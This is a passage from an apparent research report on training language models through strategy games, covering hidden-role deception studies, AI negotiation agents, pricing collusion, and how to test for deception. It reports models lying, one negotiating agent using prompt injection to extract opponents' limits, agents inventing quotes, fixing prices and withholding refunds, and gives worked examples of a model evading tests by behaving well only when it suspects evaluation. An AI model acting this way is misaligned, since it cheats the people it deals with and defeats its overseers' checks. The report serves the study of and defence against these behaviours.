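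The two studies therefore suggest opposite conclusions. Mirakhor measured deception more directly than Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who inferred it from wins, so Mirakhor's result casts doubt on their earlier conclusion. But Mirakhor's result also depends on the set-up. The software checked what players said against the record of the game and organised meetings into stages. Removing the stages made crewmates 21.6 percentage points less accurate at choosing whom to eject. *Lies We Can See* (2026) makes the general point that researchers can't attribute results like these to the models themselves without varying the prompts, memory and planning tools the models are given.

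Other games don't show a consistent advantage for either side. On Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard separate from Patel's, 25 models' win rates in Clocktower as good and as evil have a correlation of about 0.76, so models that are better at one side tend to be better at the other. Most models played fewer than 70 matches, though, and the prompts made them consider several explanations of the evidence, which significantly improved play across the board, according to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*. In a Werewolf benchmark that The Decoder reported on, GPT-5 manipulated others successfully 93% of the time on both of the first two days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, but it excelled as a villager.

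Deception may also be less useful than it seems. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2, an older open model. Its impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and rarely told outright lies. They became more evasive when others suspected them, but this was not reliably linked to winning. Evasion can therefore be a model's main form of deception even without game training, which matters because He et al. found that such training pushed a model towards concealment outside the games.

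### Trust and suspicion

A good defender needs to believe honest statements as well as reject false ones. In *Four Bridges*, agents often did badly at this. Among agents that received an honest warning about the death room, 44% of those that voiced doubts about the warning went in, compared with 21% of those that didn't.

Six of the eight models deceived far less when Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to zero. The uninformed agents also began to believe honest warnings. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games in which somebody entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. But Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive at high rates, and some informed agents, usually Grok, lied outright when the others asked whether they knew.

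Shi and colleagues show how an agent can lose out by trusting too readily. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, its payoff averaged 0.02 per round, while theirs averaged 2.62. If the Claude agents always ordered the expensive meal, these figures imply that Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time. Unlike Claude, Llama seemed to treat announcements as promises. Letting Llama announce last gave it more information but left it slightly worse off, because it trusted what it heard.

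Defenders who can inspect a model's internal activity can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained one to tell whether Phi-4 had been instructed to act honestly or dishonestly. When tested only on what Phi-4 said in Among Us, the probe scored a deceptive statement as more likely to be dishonest than an honest one about 98% of the time. Deceptive statements came almost entirely from impostors, so the probe may partly have been detecting the role. A customer dealing with someone else's model can't run this test.

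### How models compare with people

Most of these games involved only AI players, so they can't show whether a model would fool a person more easily than another person would. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia (another name for Werewolf) played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 games played by people. They removed the players' roles from the transcripts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to pick out the two mafia members in each game.

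| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
| Expected from random guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Found both | 8% | 13% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceived better than people did, but these numbers are not enough to support that. The detector did worse on the GPT-4o games, but random guessing would also have done slightly worse on them, so the detector's margin over chance differed by only about 4 percentage points. The detector also guessed repeatedly about the same games, once after each day, so there is too little independent data to rule out luck. On the fourth day it did better on the GPT-4o games than on the human ones, though few games lasted that long.

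GPT-4o's messages were also much longer, averaging 110 words to the human players' 6, so the detector may have found one style easier to judge for reasons unrelated to deception. The detector was itself a language model. A fairer test would have people look for the mafia in games where humans and models play together.

### What abstaining would change

Models don't need deliberate game training to deceive. The best evidence comes from Llama 3.3, an older model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list it among the models with no reinforcement learning except perhaps from human feedback, so Meta probably never rewarded it for winning games. Given only the rules of Among Us, it cast suspicion on innocent players, and after killing one it considered calling an emergency meeting to create confusion. Its training text may well have described such games, but a developer would find it very hard to remove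 every story about deception from the training data.

It is less clear whether ordinary training produced the skill of the best current models. Patel's 430-point gap over seven months is about 61 points a month. If ordinary training drove that improvement, and deliberate game training would add another 100 points, a developer who avoided game training would delay that extra skill by less than two months. But if OpenAI trained Astra on games like Clocktower, deliberate training would account for some of the gap, and avoiding it could make a large difference. OpenAI could settle this by disclosing whether it trained Astra on such games.

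The case against game training is therefore weakest where it assumes developers can keep strategic skill out of their models. The evidence does less to weaken the worry that deception will spread beyond games. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be almost always honest in one game and usually dishonest in another, so a model's behaviour depends heavily on how it interprets the situation. Game training could lead a model to treat more situations as calling for deception, even if it added very little skill.

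The case for game training is also weaker, because a developer who wants a model that can bargain, form alliances or see through a bluff may already have one, and better instructions might improve it further. Supporters also can't assume that a general gain in strategic skill will protect people, since the two Among Us studies disagree about which side benefits more. He and colleagues' finding that the detecting roles transferred better is more encouraging, but it came from one small model. In *Four Bridges*, telling everyone that one player had private information made most models more honest and honest warnings more effective, without any training. Developers should try simple measures like this before they train a model on games for defence.

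## What happens when strategic agents bargain for people

A person who sends an agent to bargain will judge it by the deal it brings back. The agent can improve that deal by finding terms that suit both sides better or by taking more from the other side. Suppose X and Y are negotiating over two issues, A and B. A is worth 8 points to X and 2 to Y, while B is worth 2 to X and 8 to Y.

| Outcome | X | Y | Total |
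|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| X takes A and Y takes B | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| X pretends to value B highly, and takes A and half of B | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Trading the issues creates 6 points. With the pretence, X then gains one point and Y loses four, because X ends up with half of an issue that matters much more to Y. Their combined score therefore falls by three. X's own score rises from 5 to 8 with the honest trade and then to 9 with the pretence, so a developer who rewards an agent only for its own score encourages both.

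### The agent that drove people away

The Facebook program that learned to feign interest played a similar game. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divided some books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The basic program learned to imitate people from 5,808 human negotiations. The researchers tried two ways to improve it. One was reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the basic program. The other was look-ahead, in which the program drafted ten possible replies, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the reply with the best average result. The table shows average scores against people, who believed they were talking to another person.

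| Program | Its score | The person's score | Total | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% |
| With look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% |

The program with both improvements was the only one to outscore the people it faced. But it did no better for its own side than the imitator had, and it left the other side 1.6 points worse off. When it did reach a deal, the deal was worth more in total, 15.1 points compared with the imitator's 13.8. But it kept rephrasing the same demand, and many people preferred getting nothing to giving in. Its training hadn't prepared it for this, because the imitator it practised against was much more compliant. Against that opponent it reached a deal 94% of the time and won by 8.3 points to 4.2.

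The program's feigned interest may have done less damage than its stubbornness. In Lewis and colleagues' example, only the two hats are worth anything to the program, at 5 points each. It asks for everything except the ball, then concedes four books that are worthless to it and gets both hats. The person gets 6 points. No other division would have given the two sides more than 16 points combined, so the trick didn't lower the total, but without it the person might have held out for a hat.

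### Training a small model to haggle

Today's general models have nearly the opposite problem. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that schedule meetings and buy products for a user. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost always completed the task but often got users a much worse result than they could have.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, an August 2026 paper by Wenyue Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research, tries to fix this with a training method called SocialRL. They trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in six settings and rewarded each copy from 0 to 1 based on its own side's result. For the two price settings, they first trained the model to imitate examples of bargaining.

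| Setting | What the agents negotiate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | Books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| CaSiNo | Camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Job Interview | Salary and four other terms | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Calendar | A meeting time | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Craigslist | The price of one item | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Marketplace | The price of one item | 0.17 | 0.84 |

After training, the six copies averaged 0.62, level with the much larger GPT-5.2 but below GPT-5.5's 0.71.

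About 84% of the total improvement came from three settings where one side's gain is the other's loss. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the two sides' scores add up to 1 whenever they agree on a price within the bargaining range, and in Calendar the researchers gave the two sides opposed preferences. The other three settings leave more room for trades that help both sides, but the improvement there was smaller, and the scores don't show whether the counterpart gained too.

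In the earlier example of a car sale, the seller's and buyer's limits were £2,000 apart. A buyer's agent with the untrained agent's Marketplace score would keep about £350 of that for the buyer, and one with the trained agent's score would keep about £1,680. If the sale goes ahead either way, the extra £1,330 comes from the seller. Some of this gain looks like fair protection for the buyer, because the untrained agent revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages and its opening offers averaged 96% of its limit. But about half of the gain would have been enough to reach an even split.

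In the games with several issues, Hua and colleagues used a fair and efficient deal as the benchmark for each result. The reward rises fastest around that benchmark but keeps rising beyond it. If the benchmark in the two-issue example were X's honest 8 points, their formula would reward X with 0.68 for the honest trade and 0.85 for the pretence.

The training also taught the model to make up market prices. The share of the buyer's Craigslist messages that mentioned market prices rose from 3.7% before training to 29.6% after the imitation stage. The buyer had no information about comparable items, and it invented some of the prices it cited. The researchers list this as a limitation.

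Skills transferred mainly between similar settings. Craigslist and Marketplace both involve haggling over a price. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. Job Interview involves trading across several issues. Training on it left both price scores almost unchanged, and training on Marketplace lowered the Job Interview score from 0.48 to 0.37. The two skills therefore seem partly separate, so training agents to haggle over a price probably won't teach them to find better deals for both sides.

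In a separate experiment, the model tended to get better results when it predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately, but its accuracy at identifying the counterpart's preferences had little relationship with its results. Telling the untrained model to reason about both the next action and the preferences lowered its average score across four settings from 0.45 to 0.35. Training it on examples of such reasoning raised the average to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for examples that showed only the actions.

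### Warmth against dominance

A competition run from MIT tested bargaining styles without training any models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

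Warm agents reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, which had several issues to trade, they also earned more points and created more value overall. When there was a deal, however, warm agents earned less from it and dominant agents earned more, though dominant agents created less total value. Which style earns more points on average depends on how often dominant agents fail to reach a deal. For example, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations at 50 points would average 40 points, while one that closes 60% at 60 points would average 36.

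The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pushed back on any offer below what they had revealed they would accept. Opposing agents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The person who wrote its instructions reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations.

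The agent with the best combined results worked out its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and it kept its plans hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for counterpart satisfaction. This is the best evidence in the competition that an agent can serve its user well without disadvantaging the other side. It is also evidence against the need for training, because all the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions.

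### A market with real goods

In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each got a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without further human input. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

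The company also ran three hypothetical versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of these, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another version.

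The price differences are transfers from one colleague to another. The extra deals may have created value, since both sides presumably wanted them, but some may have been deals a Haiku agent would otherwise have made.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Customers who can't tell that an agent is losing them money are unlikely to complain or switch, so developers can't rely on satisfaction surveys to show whether an agent protects its user.

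Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. In the MIT competition, by contrast, instructions mattered a great deal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites another experiment in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for their agents than when they negotiated with each other directly. Participants in these experiments wrote detailed instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees described what they wanted in an interview of less than ten minutes. A user with little skill at writing instructions may therefore do worse against an expert even if both have the same model.

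*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in a supply chain and found that a more capable model acting as buyer produced more balanced splits, rather than larger shares for the buyer. Tripling the available profit led weaker models to take a larger share as buyers, while the most capable model's share stayed fairly stable. General ability is evidently distinct from a tendency to push for more, but training on an agent's own payoff is likely to increase both.

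### When customers pay

Both sides of a negotiation can gain at someone else's expense. Suppose two sellers have costs of $1 per item and together sell 100 items at $2, making a profit of $100. If they cooperate by both charging $3 and sell 80, their profit rises to $160. The remaining customers pay $80 more in total, and another 20 go without.

Sellers collude when they coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) distinguishes overt collusion, in which sellers explicitly agree to cooperate, from tacit collusion, in which they coordinate without discussing it. Tacit collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports simulations in which prices settled by period 196 with three language-model sellers and by period 531 with four. With five, they had not settled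 after 1,000 periods.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) partly reproduced an earlier study in which language models charged above the competitive price without being told to collude. A warning in the prompt reduced the overcharging but didn't end it. Making the agents' payoffs reflect the damages they could expect to pay worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive benchmark. For example, if overcharging earns an extra $100 but carries a one-in-four chance of a $500 penalty, it loses $25 on average. Adding another active seller worked even better.

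Overcharging is only one way that a profit target can hurt outsiders. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this includes stocking the machine, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. A competitive version, the Arena, puts several models in the same market. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to get better prices from suppliers. It also joined price-fixing schemes after recognising that they could be illegal, and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's model. (Customers may have benefited when a truce to keep prices up collapsed.)

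Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six runs. In one of them, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, so cheating customers wasn't necessary for success. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5 in one round. If the $655 covers the same six runs, refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol about $109 a run, or roughly 1.5% of its balance in that round, so refusing them would have saved very little.

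In other Claude models, this behaviour changed from one release to the next. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier models formed cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. It also performed worse on the test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Claude Fable 5 had gone back to negotiating deceptively, telling a supplier about a lower quote that didn't exist. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

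These tests are limited evidence about strategic training because none of them compares a model before and after it. Models in the Arena were also told to make more money than their rivals, and complaints to the management led to nothing. The tests do show how a general model can behave when it has a profit target and nobody enforces the rules. Rewarding that behaviour in training would probably strengthen it, as happened when El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers.

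### Whether better reasoners cooperate less

Dafoe and colleagues worried that better strategists might cooperate less, and experiments with public goods games somewhat support this. In a simple version, four players have 10 points each and decide how much to put in a shared pot, which is doubled and divided equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20. If one player contributes nothing and the others still contribute everything, that player gets 25 and the others get 15, so the total falls from 80 to 70. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10.

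*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) put OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in groups with GPT-4o, a standard model. o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall, partly because GPT-4o also cooperated less in those groups. A user choosing an agent for such a group would therefore earn more with o1, but if every user chose o1, they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

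In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models still defected much more often than traditional models, even when players could join an institution that punished free-riders. Traditional models joined it more often, almost never free-rode and earned more in total.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from reasoning itself, because models such as o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other parts of their training, and neither study trained a model on games to see what changed. The evidence on punishment is also mixed. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their other models, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished more in two of three games.

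A model's strategy may depend as much on its developer as on how much it reasons. Researchers at Oxford and King's College London had models play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which any round might be the last. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*, Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and defected more as the game became more likely to end. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even then, and Anthropic's were the most forgiving. Gemini won the final tournament, closely followed by Claude, with OpenAI's models last. Gemini did relatively worse in longer games because it could permanently lose a partner's trust when it experimented with defecting.

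More recent work suggests that the rules of an interaction can make up for much of what the models lack. *CoopEval* (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas that players face only once, and tried adding repetition, reputations, contracts or a mediator. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), all the models defected without any of these additions, and contracts and mediation were the most effective at sustaining cooperation. A marketplace operator could therefore get more cooperation by offering agents binding contracts, without retraining the models. But contracts between sellers could also hold a cartel together, so the operator would have to refuse to enforce agreements that raise prices for everyone else.

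## How strategic ability and deception should be tested

A developer has to decide whether to release an agent before any customer has used it, so the decision depends on tests. A strategic model may recognise that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses testing as a game between the evaluator and the model.

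### Why clean results can mislead

Suppose a model gains 1 by misbehaving when nobody is checking and loses 9 if a tester catches it. If it puts the chance of being tested at p, misbehaving is worth:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

The model therefore misbehaves only when it estimates less than a 10% chance that it is being tested. If it behaves well in every test, it may be honest, or it may have estimated that chance to be at least 10% each time.

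A model can evade tests without being certain that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves when the chance of a test is 9%, but not when the chance is 17%. The developer runs 1,000 tests, and customers later hold 10,000 conversations with the model. If the tests look identical to the real conversations, the chance that any given conversation is a test is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the model misbehaves and the tests catch it. But suppose every test involves a company the model has never heard of, as do half of the real conversations. When the company is unfamiliar, the chance of a test is 1,000 in 6,000, or about 17%, so the model behaves. When the company is familiar, the conversation must be real, so the model misbehaves. It therefore passes all 1,000 tests and misbehaves in 5,000 real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

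Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, its goal is to insert security flaws into people's programs. The developer releases it only if it passes 1,000 tests without inserting any, and customers then use it 10,000 times. The last column of the table is calculated from the initial 50% chance of misalignment.

| How a misaligned model behaves | Chance it passes | Flaws after release | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
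|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a flaw 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Can't tell tests from real use, but chooses how often to insert flaws | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Always knows when it is being tested | 100% | Up to 10,000 | 50% |

In the middle case, the model does best by inserting a flaw about once in 1,000 programs. Realistic tests are still valuable here because they catch most misaligned models and force the rest to misbehave rarely. But a clean record still leaves a 27% chance that a model that adapts is misaligned, while the same record would almost prove that a model that doesn't adapt is safe.

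The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every flaw. If the model can cause harm that looks like an honest mistake, it can do so during the tests too. Kovařík and colleagues present these as toy models and warn against treating the exact numbers as facts about real systems.

### Whether models recognise tests and act on it

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of safety and ability tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, would do so 76% of the time. The newest model from each of the three companies behind the closed models did best. The study prompted the models to look for tests, so it measured their ability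 to recognise tests when asked. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't a good substitute for this kind of measurement, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they know they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1%.

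It is also unclear whether game training would make models better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traced this ability through the training of the open Olmo models. The base models already had internal signs of it, and imitation training strengthened these signs, which stayed stable afterwards. That is mildly reassuring about reinforcement learning in general, but rewarding a model for outguessing opponents could have a different effect. Developers who train models on games should measure that effect directly.

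### A before-and-after plan

The developer should keep a copy of the model from before the game training and give both versions the same tests. A third copy, given an equal amount of training on mathematics or code, would show whether any change came from the games.

| Question | Test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Did it get better at the games? | The training games | Win rates in deceiving and detecting roles, separately |
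| Did the skill spread? | New games and new opponents | The same win rates |
| How well can it deceive? | Tasks that instruct it to mislead someone | How often the target ends up with a false belief |
| Does it deceive without being told to? | Games with no assigned liar, and work tasks where the truth is costly | How often it misleads, including by omission |
| Does it recognise tests? | Transcripts from tests and from real use | How well it tells them apart, and whether it behaves differently |

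The third and fourth rows separate capability from propensity. A model that refuses to deceive in the third test may still be able to, so the developer should try several prompts, or a version with less safety training, before concluding that its ability is low.

If a developer uses new games to decide which version of a model to keep, as He and colleagues did in their main run, those games are no longer a fair test of that model. The developer should choose a version using one set of new games and report its results on another set.

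*Four Bridges*, the game in which one agent knows which room is deadly, is a good example of how to score these tests. Casey and colleagues tested every model against the same mix of opponents. Three AI judges from different companies labelled each message without knowing the players' roles, and fixed rules then combined the labels with the record of the game. This leaves less room for a judge's general impression of a model to affect the score than asking the judge whether the model was honest. The judges' labels led to the same verdict in 346 of 392 games. When three people classified a sample of 24 games, they agreed with the exact category 85% of the time on average.

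The work tasks need to look like real work. A developer could take real conversations, with the customers' permission, and change one fact so that the model would lose something by telling the truth. Some tests should stay secret so that later models can't be trained on them.

### How many trials are enough

If a model lies in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no lies in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean trials still allow a true rate of about 1%, which for a service that handles a million conversations a day would mean lies in 10,000 of them. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that clean trials leave possible is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the developer needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower it to 0.1%.

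Small samples also make it hard to compare models. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the other agents in 6% of its 49 informed games of *Four Bridges*, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 17%. Comparing two versions of a model takes even more trials, often thousands of conversations with each.

Repeating a few situations many times can miss deception that the same number of varied trials would probably catch. Suppose a model always lies in one in 20 situations and never in the rest. If the developer runs ten situations 30 times each, there is a 60% chance that the model lies in none of the 300 trials. If the developer runs 300 different situations once each, they would almost certainly catch it lying.

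### What existing tests measure

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, built a game that measures propensity and skill separately. In each of three missions, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and correctly accusing defectors, while defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging it without being accused. The rules stay the same in ten different stories, in which a defector might be a disloyal adventurer or a hospital worker who secretly favours some patients. Across more than 1,000 games with 12 models, these four cooperated at very different rates:

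| Model | Fantasy | Hospital | Policing | Average of ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 79% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 22% | 20% |

Developers should test each model in several settings, because a game-like story doesn't shift all models in the same direction. A developer who tested only the fantasy version would have thought Gemma far more trustworthy than Qwen, and one who tested only the policing version would have thought the opposite.

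Claude chose to defect least often but was the best at it, winning nearly half the time when it did. A test of skill alone would have ranked it as the most dangerous model, and a test of propensity alone as the safest. The skill estimate is rough because Claude defected in only 5% of missions. Models that were better at accusing defectors also tended to be better at sabotage, so training a model to detect defection might also make it better at sabotage. But this is a comparison between different models, and doesn't show that training one skill improves the other.

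*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of misbehaviour. Its taxonomy has 20 subcategories in seven groups: reward hacking, deception, gaming evaluations, undermining controls, sabotaging research, manipulating successor systems, and "influence operations", which here means slanting information given to human decision-makers. AI agents wrote 1,052 scenarios, each with one checklist for the model's answer and another for its written reasoning. Each checklist item has a weight, and a scenario counts as risky if the items the model triggers make up more than 30% of the total weight.

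Rates of risky behaviour for 11 open models ranged from 14% for GLM-5 to 73% for Qwen3-235B. GLM-5's predecessor, GLM-4.7, scored 71%. Kumarage and colleagues say this drop could reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests, and their data can't distinguish between the two. Scenarios based on games produced the most risky behaviour, at 57%, and scenarios that probed whether models notice evaluation produced the least, at 29%. This gap is consistent with models recognising tests, but the two types of scenario also test for different risks, which could also explain the gap.

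The 30% threshold can miss serious cases. If a checklist has ten equally weighted items, a scenario whose only violation is a blatant lie scores 10% and counts as safe. GLM-5 triggered at least one item in 26% of scenarios, nearly twice its headline rate. A developer using this test should read the individual violations as well as the overall score.

### Looking inside the model

If a model can behave well whenever it recognises a test, examining its internal activity might reveal what its behaviour doesn't. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simple kind of lie in *The Secret Agenda*. They gave 38 models a made-up transcript of a hidden-role game based on Secret Hitler. In the transcript, the model is the secret leader of one team, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and nobody enforces the law against lying.

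Every model lied at least once, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. A model that lied only 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. An AI system had labelled each feature by what it seemed to represent. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while models lied. Turning deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop it lying about its side, although the same technique did stop it mentioning bananas.

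In a second experiment, 149 prompts gave Llama a chance to trade on inside information. Patterns across many unlabelled features separated the answers in which Llama made the trade from those in which it refused. But when the researchers looked up the most useful features in a labelled version, the labels concerned topics such as securities regulation and trade execution, so the features may have detected the trade itself rather than any dishonesty about it.

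Other internal methods look more promising. Casey and colleagues shifted the activity of Qwen3.6-27B along an "honesty" direction that other researchers had extracted from the model, and its deception rate in *Four Bridges* fell to zero. The test covered 49 games, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Kovařík and colleagues add that a sufficiently strategic model might learn to make internal tests less informative too, though this is probably harder than fooling an ordinary benchmark.

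### Detecting lies from messages and offers

Wording alone is a weak guide to deception. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models could tell from a single message if a Werewolf player was an ordinary werewolf or an ordinary villager. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a separate analysis, werewolves appeared to use more emotional language, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), from their word list. Werewolves can also tell the truth and villagers can be mistaken, so correctly identifying a player's role doesn't show whether the message was a lie.

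A detector that correctly classifies 70% of honest messages and 70% of deceptive ones would be of little use where lies are rare. If 2% of messages are deceptive, then in 1,000 messages it would flag 14 of the 20 deceptive ones and 294 of the 980 honest ones, so more than 95% of its warnings would be false.

A better approach is to ask who would gain if an offer turned out to be false. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, did this for Diplomacy using the part of Cicero that estimates how good a set of moves is for each player. In their example, Austria asks Italy to support its unit in Serbia, and Italy had been planning to attack Vienna. The method calculates three values:

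- **Bait:** how much better off Italy would be helping than attacking, if Austria keeps its word (about 0.054).
- **Switch:** how much Italy would lose if it helps and Austria attacks Trieste instead of keeping its word (about 0.102).
- **Edge:** how much Austria would gain from Italy's help when it attacks (about 0.011).

An offer that scores high on all three looks too good to be true. A small classifier combines these scores with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between human players, 80 of them lies, it flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, asked to judge the messages directly, caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages. When the human players suspected a lie, they were right only a quarter of the time.

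The classifier still missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the method could analyse. It would mostly miss vague reassurances and omissions, and this gap is serious because He and colleagues' game training pushed their model towards concealment. The method also needs a good estimate of what each outcome is worth to each side. An agent buying a used car could get part of this from market prices, but many everyday dealings have no such estimate. A program that can calculate the advantage gained from a false offer could also help a liar choose one.

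### Training a detector and a monitor

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify the evil players in Avalon, a hidden-role game, without rewarding it for deceiving anyone. They built 250 games with dialogue written by language models, each with three good players and two evil ones. They first trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a good player's reasoning, then with a reward that depended partly on whether it identified the evil players.

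The best version correctly named the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 16. This is some evidence that a small model can learn to detect deception from labelled examples, without practising deception itself. The results were less clear in 20 games between humans, where every trained version was better than the untrained model at identifying evil players round by round, but some were no better at naming exactly who was evil at the end. Saad and colleagues haven't tested the detector outside Avalon or checked whether it also became a better liar.

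A detector can also help during training, if the developer penalises the model for whatever it catches. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, treat this as a game of partial information. The usual score depends only on the final result, so an agent can gain by hiding how it got there. They add a monitor, which reads the full record and earns a reward for exposing deception, and a fixed verifier, which checks the monitor's evidence and penalises unsupported accusations. The agent's payoff becomes:

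task reward − λ × verified deception

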